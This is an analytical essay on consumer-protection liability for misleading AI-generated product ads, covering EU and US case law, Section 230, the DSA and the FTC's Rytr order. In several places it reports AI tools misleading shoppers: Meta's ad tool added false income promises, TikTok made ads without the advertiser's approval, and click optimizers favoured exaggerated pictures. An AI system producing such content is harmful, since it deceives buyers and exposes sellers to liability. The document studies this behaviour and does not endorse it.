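The author hadn't agreed to the video, but she may not have been the one selling the book on Shopee. The shop that listed it would have accepted Shopee's terms and might have had an AI tool switched on by default. That could count as agreement in a weak sense, but it is very different from approving a video that presents a horror novel as a children's adventure.

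The second video was still up almost three weeks after Shopee tightened its rules for creators. If a creator had posted it, the altered cover would have broken the rule against changing a product's design. In its terms, Shopee gives an address for reporting inaccurate AI content and says it will investigate, but Shopee alone decides whether to remove it. In this case, about five months passed between the author's discovery and the removal.

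Less is known about TikTok Shop. The sellers in The Straits Times who found wrongly sized calendars and warped book covers were on both platforms, but on TikTok Shop the errors could have more sources. Affiliates, who earn a commission for promoting other people's products, can make AI videos of goods they have never held. TikTok may also generate ads itself. According to Parisi, the video game publisher Finji complained in February that TikTok had created AI ads for it without approval, including one that depicted a Black character in a way Finji called racist and sexualized. Finji's case makes it plausible that TikTok's software also made the sellers' videos, but doesn't establish it.

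Brands can't easily stop affiliates from using AI. They can withhold commission, which makes the videos less profitable but doesn't take them down. The appliance maker SharkNinja has told its affiliates that they will lose their commission if they use AI. Its chief commercial officer wants "real consumers seeing real products being used by real people", according to EMARKETER's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop’s affiliate playbook*.

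### Can a platform police pictures that make it money?

Platforms have a financial reason to tolerate misleading pictures, because clicks and sales bring in revenue. Meta earned around $196 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Next Web. This incentive matters even if no one at Meta wants misleading ads. A team that builds a tool to raise engagement can measure its success within days, but removing misleading pictures shows up in the same figures mainly as lost clicks.

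TikTok's automated ad system, GMV Max, has begun distributing more AI-generated product videos, according to *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), the Chinese news site ifeng's summary of a Business Insider report. In some of them, AI-generated people use a pressure washer or a pet brush that cleans everything in seconds, in ways that defy physics. Showing a brush do in seconds what really takes half an hour appears to break TikTok's own rules against false claims.

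The platforms' best answer is that they need shoppers to come back. EMARKETER argues that low-quality AI content is a greater risk for marketplaces than for other sites, since people who lose money on a product that doesn't exist are unlikely to become loyal customers. Shopee's request for size charts is consistent with this interest, because buyers who choose the right size return fewer items.

The argument is stronger for marketplaces than for platforms that charge by the click, which would earn more from the exaggerated picture of the bag. In the earlier example, a marketplace paid only for bags that buyers keep would have 104 such sales with the exaggerated picture and 95 with the accurate one. At $6 a sale, the exaggerated picture would bring in an extra $54, but it would also cause 21 more returns. If each extra return cost the marketplace more than about $2.57 in handling, refunds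 or lost future business, the accurate picture would be more profitable.

That calculation works only if the marketplace counts the cost of lost customers, which takes months to appear, and connects it to the picture. The marketplace may miss that connection because a shopper who stops buying bags online doesn't usually explain that the coffee cup in the picture was too small.

The platforms do enforce their rules. EMARKETER reports that TikTok Shop rejected 1.4 million seller applications in the first half of 2025. But that figure measures TikTok's effort to screen sellers. Judging how well it polices pictures would require knowing how many misleading ones got through.

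Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop bans AI-generated voices and static-image content from its promotional livestreams* (2026) reports that the June ban on AI voices also covered shoppable videos. But Business Insider's July report described AI-generated people presenting clothes in mechanical voices. Either the ban has exceptions or TikTok wasn't applying it consistently.

AI-generated video ads for products that don't exist were drawing millions of views in November, before Black Friday, according to *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026), an AFP report. Some of the ads suggested H&M stocked an ornate heated robe, and the retailer had to tell customers it didn't. In an October survey cited in the report, 43% of Americans said AI-generated ads had duped them. People may not know whether AI made the ad that fooled them, so the figure is only a rough guide.

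Maggie McGaugh, who orders such products and unpacks them on Instagram, buys mainly through the marketplace Temu because it refunds customers whose goods never arrive. Most of her orders do arrive, but the products are smaller than in the ads or made of cheap costume fabric, and a delivery guarantee does little to protect shoppers from misleading pictures.

Complaints to regulators are also a poor measure of the problem. In February 2026 Singapore's government said that neither its consumer association nor its competition and consumer regulator had received any complaints about misleading AI-generated ads, according to Marketing-Interactive's *AI-generated ads under scrutiny, but no complaints lodged with Singapore watchdogs*. The novelist found the video of her book the following month and took the matter to her publisher.

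## Is the advertiser liable for a misleading picture that nobody intended?

An advertiser can break consumer law in both the United States and the European Union by using a misleading picture, even if nobody meant it to mislead. If an optimizer selects a picture that makes a 30 cm handbag look 48 cm wide, a regulator can make the seller stop using it without proving that anyone intended to deceive. What the seller has to pay in refunds, damages or fines often depends on what it knew or should have known.

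The FTC's deception test concerns what a picture conveys to reasonable shoppers, regardless of the advertiser's intent. Willis notes in *Deception by Design* (2020) that most state laws against deceptive practices don't require intent either, partly because it is hard to prove. Evidence of intent is still powerful in court, and lawyers often use testimony or business records to show that a company meant to mislead. When software chose the picture of the bag, there may be no such records.

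### A false brochure despite careful checks

The leading European case involved Team4 Travel and CHS Tour Services, rival agencies in Innsbruck, Austria, that sold ski courses and winter holidays to British school groups. Team4's brochure for winter 2012 described certain hotels as "exclusive", meaning no other agency could offer them on the dates given.

*CHS Tour Services GmbH contre Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes how carefully Team4 had prepared this claim. Its director had checked that no other agency had booked and that the hotels would have no room for another group. The contracts reserved the rooms for Team4, required its written consent to any change and set penalties for a breach. The hotels broke these contracts by also giving beds to CHS for the same dates. Team4 didn't know this when it sent out the brochure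 in September 2010.

CHS asked a court to forbid the claim of exclusivity. Two Austrian courts refused, and the appeal court reasoned that Team4 had acted with professional diligence. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the CJEU whether a trader's diligence mattered if its claim was false and likely to mislead.

The CJEU ruled that a practice can be misleading under Article 6 of the UCPD even if the trader showed no lack of diligence. The UCPD's general clause requires a lack of diligence, but Article 6, on misleading actions, doesn't mention it. The CJEU reasoned that Article 6 concerns the consumer's side of a practice, whereas diligence concerns the trader's. If authorities had to prove a lack of diligence, the specific rules on misleading practices would have no practical effect.

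This leaves a seller whose optimizer picked the picture of the enlarged bag with little defense. Team4 had questioned the hotels and negotiated penalties, which is more than many sellers do to check a generated picture. It also had a contractual promise that its claim would be true, which sellers who use Meta's image tools don't get.

### One wrong date in a letter to one customer

The CJEU applied the same approach to a clerical error in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). In April 2010 a Hungarian cable television customer, Szabó, asked his provider, UPC, which period his annual bill covered, because he wanted to cancel when it ended. UPC told him that the period ran until 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. Szabó relied on the later date and had to pay two providers for the same period, and UPC billed him another 5,243 forints (about €19). The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000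 forints.

A Budapest court set the fine aside. It reasoned that UPC hadn't meant to mislead anyone, that one mistake affecting one customer wasn't a "practice", and that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. The CJEU rejected all three arguments. The UCPD sets no minimum number of affected consumers, and a customer would find it extremely difficult to prove that a company had harmed others too. The CJEU called the alleged lack of intention "entirely irrelevant" because the directive lets authorities stop a practice without proof of intention or negligence.

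The point about a single customer matters when software shows different pictures to different shoppers, because a seller can't defend a misleading picture by arguing that only a few people saw it. But it may be harder to prove that a picture is misleading, since pictures rarely contain an error as clear-cut as a wrong date.

### When state of mind affects what the advertiser pays

Neither case settled what penalty an innocent trader should face. CHS had asked only for an order against the brochure's claim. In the UPC case, the CJEU left penalties to the member states, which may consider how often the practice occurred, whether it was intentional and how much harm it did.

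A 2019 amendment to the UCPD added a list of factors for authorities to weigh when they set penalties, including the scale and duration of the infringement, what the trader did to repair the harm, and the trader's financial gain, where data are available. The list doesn't mention intention, but an authority can treat it as an aggravating factor. An optimizer's records could make the gain unusually easy to estimate, because they show how many more sales the misleading picture led to than the accurate one.

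Consumers harmed by an unfair practice also have a right to compensation, but member states can set conditions. Germany, for example, allows these damages only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently.

In the United States, the FTC can order an advertiser to stop a deceptive practice without proving knowledge, but it usually has to prove more to obtain money. For decades it avoided this by asking federal judges for refunds along with an injunction. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans whose fine print hid their true cost. A lower court had ordered the businesses and their owner to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, on which the agency had relied, authorizes injunctions but not refunds.

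The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the act. If the advertiser broke a specific FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise it must first obtain a final order in its own proceedings, then convince a judge that a reasonable person would have known the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent". In 1993 a federal appeals court upheld refunds on this basis against Figgie International, which had promoted heat detectors as life-saving fire alarms although they often reacted too late. Buyers could get a full refund, even though the detectors weren't worthless.

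Section 19 is poorly suited to accidental pictures. If software made the image of the enlarged bag and nobody reviewed the image, a court may not find anything that a reasonable person would have recognized as dishonest. The FTC could stop the seller from using the picture but might not be able to recover the money the picture brought in. State attorneys general and private lawsuits can fill part of this gap.

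An advertiser that breaks an FTC rule owes civil penalties only if it knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule. These penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. No FTC rule covers product pictures in general, though a 2024 rule bans testimonials from people who don't exist, which could apply to an AI-generated woman who praises the bag. The FTC can also notify companies of practices it has already condemned in contested cases. A company that continues such a practice after receiving a notice may owe penalties, but only if it actually knew the practice was unlawful.

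California's laws distinguish between careful and careless sellers. The state's false advertising statute covers claims that the advertiser knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading. Under the state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a business can avoid damages if it proves that it made an honest error despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, and if it gives the buyer an appropriate remedy.

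An advertiser's state of mind can also affect what a competitor recovers. In *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), a case about handbags fitted with counterfeit magnetic snaps, the Supreme Court ruled that a trademark owner can claim the infringer's profits without proving that it acted willfully, though the infringer's state of mind remains highly important. The section of the Lanham Act that governs these awards also covers false advertising, so a rival bag maker could probably rely on the same reasoning.

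| Consequence | State of mind required | Could test data matter? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order to stop | None | Not on this point |
| FTC refunds where no rule applies | A reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent | Yes |
| Penalty for breaking an FTC rule | Actual or fairly implied knowledge | Yes |
| Penalty for breaking an FTC order | None | For the amount |
| EU order to stop | None | Not on this point |
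| EU fine | Varies by country, and intention can affect the amount | Yes |
| Consumer damages in Germany | Intention or negligence | Yes |

### What does an advertiser know when a picture wins?

Where knowledge matters, the seller's own test results may be the best evidence of it. Suppose the picture of the enlarged bag gets more clicks than the accurate one, and its buyers return the bag four times as often. One can argue that the seller is then on notice, which means that it has enough information to be expected to investigate:

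1. The seller has records showing that one picture gets more clicks and a higher return rate than another picture of the same bag.
2. A company can't plead ignorance of its own records, at least if its staff use them to run the campaign.
3. Both groups of buyers received the same bag, so the difference in returns comes from the pictures or from the kinds of buyers they attracted.
4. If a picture attracts more people and disappoints more of them, the likeliest reason is that it promises something the bag doesn't have.
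5. A reasonable seller who saw this pattern would compare the picture with the bag and notice the error.

On this argument, the seller should have known about the problem from the day the pattern became clear, even if nobody looked.

The usual reply is that a click-through rate doesn't show why people clicked. The picture may have gotten more clicks because the light was warmer or shoppers liked the café. Even Chen and colleagues' reward model was often wrong about which picture would get more clicks. If a high click-through rate were enough to put a seller on notice, every successful ad would be suspect.

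This reply works when clicks are the only evidence, but it is much weaker once there is data on returns. In the earlier example, chance alone would produce a gap in return rates that large only about once in a thousand tests. The gap could still have an innocent explanation. For example, a prettier picture may attract impulse buyers, who return more of everything. The seller can check this by reading the reasons customers give for their returns. Impulse buyers would tend to write "changed my mind", while misled buyers would tend to write "smaller than expected".

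The premise about records is also open to challenge. Clicks may appear in the platform's dashboard and returns in the warehouse's system, and a small seller may never compare them. When company officers have made similar excuses in FTC cases, American courts have treated them as knowing about a deception if they were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or if they suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. A seller that has compared clicks with returns and ignored the result comes close to that standard. One that never compared them looks careless, which could be enough for damages in Germany or a claim under California's false advertising statute, but perhaps not for refunds under Section 19.

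Test data also can't give the seller every kind of knowledge. Returned bags show that buyers were disappointed, but not that the FTC has condemned the practice. The argument is most convincing as a case for a duty to check. The seller may have had no reason to suspect the picture in the first week. A seller who leaves it up a month later, after dozens of returns marked "smaller than expected", is choosing to do so.

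### Deception without a deceiver

Accidental deception also occurs without optimizers. Dickinson (2026) explains in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* that the complex process of developing an app can unintentionally produce a manipulative design. Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää report in *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns* that researchers disagree about how much the designer's purpose matters. But a court can question an app's designers about their choices, whereas an optimizer may have chosen the picture of the bag without any human involvement.

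Willis, a law professor, argues that such cases will become normal. Her central claim is that algorithms that optimize only for profit will inevitably deceive consumers when doing so is profitable. This applies to the bag example only if the misleading picture is still more profitable after the cost of returns. The published evidence on product pictures doesn't support a claim as strong as "inevitably."

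Her argument about proof is more persuasive. Courts usually decide whether an ad is deceptive by examining it or testing it on a sample of consumers. An optimizer may have made thousands of versions, too many to analyse in a lawsuit. It may also have shown each version to people selected by criteria that a researcher can't reproduce, when they were most likely to respond. A survey participant looking calmly at the bag in an office doesn't see it under the same conditions as someone scrolling past it at midnight.

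Willis therefore wants courts to ask what the customers believed. If a company's customers bought under a false belief about something material, courts should presume the company caused that belief unless it can show the belief came from elsewhere. For the bag, a regulator could ask buyers still waiting for delivery how wide they think it is. If most of them answered "about 48 cm", the seller would have to explain why, and the regulator wouldn't need to know which variant each buyer had seen. The seller might answer that a popular review video had got the size wrong.

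Under her other proposal, the video wouldn't protect the seller from liability, because exploiting consumers' confusion for profit would be unfair whatever caused the confusion. That would be difficult to fit into the FTC Act, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A seller could argue that buyers could have avoided the injury by reading "30 cm" in the listing. The presumption is easier to defend, since the seller can find out what it showed people far more easily than they can. Either rule would give the seller a reason to limit its optimizer to pictures that leave shoppers with accurate beliefs.

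Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address the lack of intent more generally in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare an AI program to an agent who acts on someone's behalf but intends nothing. They propose that the law either presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care from the people who design and use it. They also argue that a business that replaces an employee with software should owe the same care as before.

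Their examples come from defamation and copyright, not advertising. A chatbot asked to list another person's crimes may invent some, so the user should take reasonable steps to verify the answer before publishing it. A seller who publishes a generated picture of a bag is in much the same position, but can check the picture more easily.

Their theory adds little to deciding whether there was a violation, because deception law already ignores intent. They would also keep strict liability wherever the law applies it to people. The theory would have more effect on penalties. If penalties required only a failure to take reasonable care, instead of actual knowledge, a seller who ignored the returns could owe penalties that it can't owe now.

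Tort law probably wouldn't treat the misleading picture as intended just because the seller could expect one to turn up. Some might argue otherwise from a rule, cited by Ayres and Balkin, that people intend a consequence if they act while substantially certain it will follow. If 1% of generated pictures noticeably exaggerate the size of the bag, a seller who tests 500 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one, though she doesn't know which one it is or whether it will win the test. But American tort law generally applies this rule only to harm to a particular person or small group, because otherwise every carmaker would count as intending the crashes it can statistically expect.

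Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They do not think this requires making AI systems legal persons. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents held on to goals and developed their own strategies. An optimizer that only shifts traffic to the most-clicked picture has no strategy in this sense, though an agent that plans a whole campaign after being told to double sales might have one.

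### Is this too harsh on honest sellers?

Liability without fault could make honest sellers too cautious. A seller who can break the law by accident may stop testing pictures, including harmless ones, and go back to photographing the bag on a white sheet. Liability can frighten the seller who decides whether to use the software, so Ayres and Balkin's answer to a similar worry about free speech, that software can't be frightened into silence, is incomplete here.

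The mildest consequence of liability is an order to stop using the misleading picture, which the seller has no good reason to keep. But FTC orders have typically lasted 20 years, and a seller who breaks one, even by mistake, can face penalties.

Checking is hardest for small sellers. At a minute per picture, 4,000 variants would take 67 hours. But a small seller doesn't have to generate that many, and an optimizer that moves traffic to the best-performing pictures shows most of the others to very few people. Checking the ten most-shown pictures would take ten minutes and could protect most shoppers. If a misleading picture was still published, the check wouldn't be a defence, as Team4's case shows, but it would help the seller argue for a lower fine.

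The concern about losing harmless variety is easier to answer, because an error counts only if it is material. The seller can still show the bag in a café, on a beach or next to a croissant, as long as the objects around it don't misrepresent its size. Cautious sellers would probably also drop some lawful pictures to avoid the risk of liability, especially close-ups in which the leather looks slightly richer than it is, but shoppers wouldn't lose much.

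In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, Hurwitz (2020) argues that the worst manipulative designs almost certainly break existing consumer law, and that regulators should use that law before asking for broader rules. EDRi, by contrast, argues that the EU's current rules were written before self-learning optimization became standard and impose no general duty to design services fairly. Hurwitz is right that existing law already prohibits misleading pictures, even when nobody intended to mislead. But the law doesn't clearly require sellers to give an optimizer any goal besides clicks, so EDRi has a point about prevention.

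One compromise would be a safe harbour, a rule that protects businesses that take specified precautions. Ayres and Balkin suggest one for copyright, under which AI companies would have a defence if they took reasonable steps to reduce copying. For product pictures, a safe harbour could spare a seller from penalties if she checked the leading variants, read the reasons for returns and quickly withdrew any picture that was wrong. She should still have to give refunds, because her precautions don't help a buyer who expected a 48 cm bag and got a 30 cm one, and she let software choose the picture.

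## When do agencies, platforms and toolmakers share the liability?

Agencies, platforms and toolmakers can share the seller's liability for a misleading picture if they helped to make it. Advertising agencies are the easiest to hold liable. Platforms have strong protection when they show pictures that sellers upload, but much less when their own software generates them. A company that only supplies the image model faces the least risk, especially from the FTC.

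### What an agency should have noticed

In the United States, an advertising agency is liable for a deceptive ad if it took an active part in preparing the ad and knew, or should have known, that the ad was deceptive. The advertiser can be ordered to stop running the ad even if it had no reason to suspect a problem.

The leading case, *Standard Oil Company of California v. FTC* (1978), was also about a misleading picture. Television commercials for Chevron gasoline with an additive called F-310 showed a clear balloon on a car's exhaust pipe, which filled with black smoke before the car used the new gasoline and with clear gas afterwards. Viewers could conclude that the additive removed the pollution, though it only reduced it. The advertising agency, BBD&O, had relied on its client's technical data, but a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding against it too, because nobody needed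 engineering expertise to see what the balloons implied.

By the same reasoning, an agency may be able to rely on a bag maker's test results, but it should understand what its own pictures convey. An agency that writes the prompts and approves the variants clearly takes an active part. Whether it should have known that the 30 cm bag looked 48 cm wide depends on what the client gave it. If the brief stated the width, the agency could have compared it with the cup. If the client sent only a photo, the agency has a better defence, at least until the client forwards a month of returns showing that buyers found the bag smaller than expected.

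An agency that uploads the client's photo and leaves the rest to the platform is harder to classify. It didn't prepare the misleading version, but it chose the software and set it to maximize clicks.

EU law has no equivalent test of what the agency knew. The UCPD's definition of a trader includes "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader", so an authority can treat the agency as a trader in its own right. The ruling on Team4's brochure suggests that even a careful agency could face an order to stop. Hiring an agency doesn't protect the seller. In Germany, for example, competitors can get an injunction against a business over unfair advertising by anyone it has engaged, even if the business didn't know about it.

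### Pictures that a platform only hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a seller uploads a misleading picture of a bag to Instagram, a buyer generally can't win damages from Meta for showing it. But Section 230 doesn't protect a platform that is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content.

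Courts decide this by asking whether the platform materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In a 2008 case, the flat-sharing site Roommates.com had required users to state their sex and whether they would bring children, and made them choose from fixed answers, so it had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles. A dating site that asks for similar details would still have protection if a user lied about someone, because the form doesn't contribute to the lie.

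In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied the test to ordinary shopping ads. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her toddler through a Facebook ad, but it looked completely different from the one pictured. Christopher Calise ordered a car engine assembly kit that never arrived. They alleged that Meta courted advertisers in China even though it knew that nearly 30% of those advertisers' ads broke its rules.

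The court considered Meta's help to advertisers neutral, since honest and dishonest sellers could both use it. Section 230 therefore barred the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. It did not bar the claims that Meta had broken a promise to its users to act against deceptive ads, because that duty would come from a contract, not from Meta's role as a publisher.

In September 2025 the trial judge, Jeffrey White, let the contract claims against Meta proceed and called the company's disclaimer of liability for other people's ads "unconscionable", according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. Meta has appealed, arguing that its terms describe what it hopes to do about fraud and promise nothing specific. Consumer groups support the buyers in a brief published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026). A buyer whose bag is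 smaller than it looked might make the same contract claim, but only if the platform had promised to do something about misleading product pictures.

### Pictures that a platform generates

Since 2019 scammers have used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, to promote fake investments on Facebook. Unlike Groschen and Calise, Forrest alleges that Meta's software made the ads, by assembling and optimizing them. In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts in California refused to dismiss the case, because whether the tools were neutral was a question of fact. The claims for negligence and misuse of Forrest's likeness survived, according to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, thinks Section 230 should have applied and that Pitts accepted vague allegations.

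Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg on March 24, 2026 clarify when Section 230 protects a platform. Both concerned scam ads for Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta. He held that it did not protect Meta in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that the company's generative AI had produced some of the ads' images and text.

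The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the *Bouck* opinion. It describes a Reuters journalist who asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an ad about earning 10% a week. The tool wrote the ad and added new promises, including "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the software wouldn't have written this without the scammers' prompts, but still regarded the words as Meta's creation.

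On this reasoning, Section 230 would protect a platform whose optimizer merely favoured a misleading picture that the seller had uploaded. It probably wouldn't protect a platform whose software had added an undersized cup beside the bag. The platform's contribution would be even clearer than in *Bouck*, where the software elaborated on a false promise supplied by scammers, because the bag's seller supplied an accurate photo and the software added the only misleading part. Tools that crop or recombine a seller's own pictures fall in between, and *Forrest* may show how courts will treat them.

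*Bouck* would be less useful for proving what the platform knew. Helping someone else commit fraud is unlawful in California only if the helper knows about the fraud. Seeborg thought that even a cursory look at the stock ads would have raised suspicion, and he didn't accept Meta's reply that software had reviewed them. Tushnet (2026) objects in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that this penalizes a company for having automated review instead of none. Unlike the stock ads, a bag that looks 48 cm wide isn't suspicious by itself. A marketplace that has "30 cm" in the product listing could detect the mismatch, but an ad platform with only the photo could not.

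In June 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* anyway, under a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions about securities. Goldman (2026) points out in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the argument that got the plaintiffs past Section 230 also led to the dismissal, because if Meta had created the false statements, the suit was about Meta's own misstatements to investors. Handbag buyers wouldn't face this obstacle, since a handbag isn't a security. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it.

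Appeals courts could widen or narrow the protection platforms get from Section 230. In another case, the Ninth Circuit (2026) again found that Meta hadn't materially contributed to other people's content, but three judges wrote or joined opinions arguing that the court reads Section 230 too broadly. The appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's algorithmic recommendations can be its own speech. In those states, a platform might lose the protection just by choosing which picture of the bag to show.

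The *Forrest* case also shows why platforms' records matter. In August 2026 Pitts found that Meta had been grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about how its tools had altered the scam ads. Where the delivery data are incomplete, the court will assume that viewers saw every optimization Meta's software created for an ad. A hearing on Meta's immunity was due by the end of the year, according to an AFP report in The Standard. If a platform can't show which version of the bag it displayed, a court might make a similar assumption.

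Losing Section 230 protection doesn't by itself make a platform liable, because someone still has to show that it broke the law. *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016) is the closest guide. LeadClick managed a network of marketers who promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites. A federal appeals court held that a company is liable for deception if it knows about it and either takes part directly or has the authority to control the content. A platform clearly controls the pictures it generates. The FTC would still have to prove that the platform knew they were deceptive, which may be difficult until buyers complain.

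### The EU's hosting exemption

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, protects companies that store other people's content. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, the host can also lose this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

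The exemption covers only hosts that play a neutral role. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that a marketplace plays an active role if it helps sellers by optimizing how their offers look or promoting them. A marketplace that adds an AI-generated café background to a seller's photo of a bag to attract more clicks fits that description well. The DSA's preamble also excludes information the platform itself provides from the exemption, so a host would struggle to claim it for a picture its own software made.

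Two rulings in 2026 narrowed the exemption further. The first, on June 16, covered two joined cases, one about age checks on pornography sites and one about Coyote, a driver-assistance service. The court held that an operator exercises control over users' information if it uses an algorithm, in its own interest, to determine under what conditions, how and in what order the service shows that information (quoted in Dirkzwager's *New CJEU judgment*). Ad optimizers use algorithms this way. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) concludes that a host may lose its exemption if its algorithms go beyond categorizing and indexing content.

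The second ruling, described in the CJEU's press release *Multimedia platforms* (2026), concerned a €750,000 fine that Italy's communications regulator had imposed on Google over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. Google shared advertising revenue with the creator and, before agreeing to do so, had reviewed the channel's main theme and its most viewed or newest videos. The Court decided that a company that does this can't claim to be a neutral host. A footnote adds that a platform can lose the exemption even if, because of automated processing, it never becomes aware of the content. A platform therefore couldn't keep the exemption just because none of its employees had seen the picture of the bag.

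If courts read these rulings broadly, few platforms that rank ads will keep the exemption. Platforms can reply that both cases concerned the older E-Commerce Directive, and that the DSA's preamble says automatic recommendations don't by themselves give a host specific knowledge of illegal content. But the DSA's hosting rule is nearly identical to the old one, and the June ruling is about control as well as knowledge.

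*Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, matters less for product pictures because it concerns personal data, which a picture of a bag doesn't contain. Someone had posted a woman's photographs and phone number on a Romanian marketplace, in an ad that falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The CJEU (2025) held that the marketplace was responsible for the personal data in the ad under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and couldn't use the hosting exemption to avoid it. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces’ Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls this a departure from long-standing case law, while LexBlog warns against drawing broad conclusions from such unusual facts. The ruling might matter if a platform's software altered a photograph of a real model, as Meta's did in the Van Rysel ad.

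Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) points out that a platform that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable. An authority must still find a breach of a law such as the UCPD. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that the UCPD's ban on disguised advertising couldn't be used against a newspaper publisher that had printed paid articles without marking them as ads. A platform that only displays the seller's picture can compare itself to that publisher, but one that redraws the bag for the seller is doing an agency's work and is arguably a trader acting on the seller's behalf.

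Platforms also have their own duties. They are traders when they offer services to consumers, so they must not mislead consumers about those services. The DSA requires marketplaces to design their sites so that sellers can provide legally required product information. Under Article 6, a marketplace also loses the exemption from consumer law if the average consumer would think that the marketplace itself had provided the product or the information about it. An AI-generated video that plays automatically on a product page, like the one Shopee showed for the Singaporean novel, might give that impression.

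### Rytr and the makers of AI tools

A toolmaker that never deals with shoppers can still violate Section 5 of the US FTC Act if it gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive the public. The FTC tried this theory of liability against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool could turn a few words from a user into a detailed product review, with specifics the user hadn't supplied. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC also called the service unfair because it had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and an order approved that December banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

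Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson, who later became chairman, argued that the same theory would condemn anyone who made pencils, printers or word processors, since people can use all of these to create false ads. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

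The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* still recognizes that suppliers can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material. Regina, a vacuum cleaner company, lost such a case in 1963 after supplying retailers with inflated list prices to use in their ads. An image tool that returns a finished picture of an enlarged bag arguably also supplies deceptive material. But the FTC decided that the complaint accused Rytr only of having customers who might have used its tool to create deceptive material, not of creating any itself. In *Bouck*, by contrast, Seeborg regarded the software's words as Meta's own.

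The order also allows liability for products that are inherently deceptive, but a general image tool has many honest uses. The remaining basis for liability is that the toolmaker knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive. Buyers' complaints about enlarged bags could give a toolmaker that knowledge, if the complaints reached it. A toolmaker that sees only uploads and prompts may not know which pictures the seller published.

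The FTC is therefore unlikely to pursue the maker of a general image tool for now. Its reversal doesn't bind state attorneys general or a future commission, and in *No More Rytr's Block* the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the reversal to increase uncertainty in the longer term.

In the EU, the UCPD would be difficult to apply to a toolmaker that never deals with shoppers, because it probably isn't promoting the bag. The AI Act requires the toolmaker to mark its images as AI-generated, but not to check the width of the bag they show. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. However, it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bag that turns out too small.

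### One enlarged bag, four possible defendants

Suppose a seller uploads an accurate photo of the 30 cm bag. The platform's image tool, which is on by default, enlarges the bag so that it looks 48 cm wide. This version gets more clicks, so the platform's optimizer shows it widely. The tool uses another company's AI model, and an agency manages the seller's account. Neither the seller nor the agency ever sees the altered image.

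| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | FTC order and state-law claims likely, FTC refunds harder | Order to stop likely, contract claims possible |
| Agency | Liable only if it took an active part and should have known | Possibly a trader, even without knowledge |
| Platform | Section 230 defence weak, knowledge hard to prove at first | Exemption probably lost, arguably a trader acting for the seller |
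| Maker of the AI model | Little risk unless it knew or had reason to know | Little risk under current consumer law |

The seller's best argument is that she never made the claim. Team4 and UPC wrote the statements at issue in their cases, whereas this seller supplied a truthful photo that someone else's software changed.

That argument will probably fail against an order to stop. The ad ran in her name, she received the money, and she had agreed to terms that allowed the changes. American law also holds a business responsible for what its agents say when selling for it, including statements it forbade. But a court might distinguish a platform that alters pictures without asking from a salesperson the seller hired. No American or EU court appears to have decided this yet.

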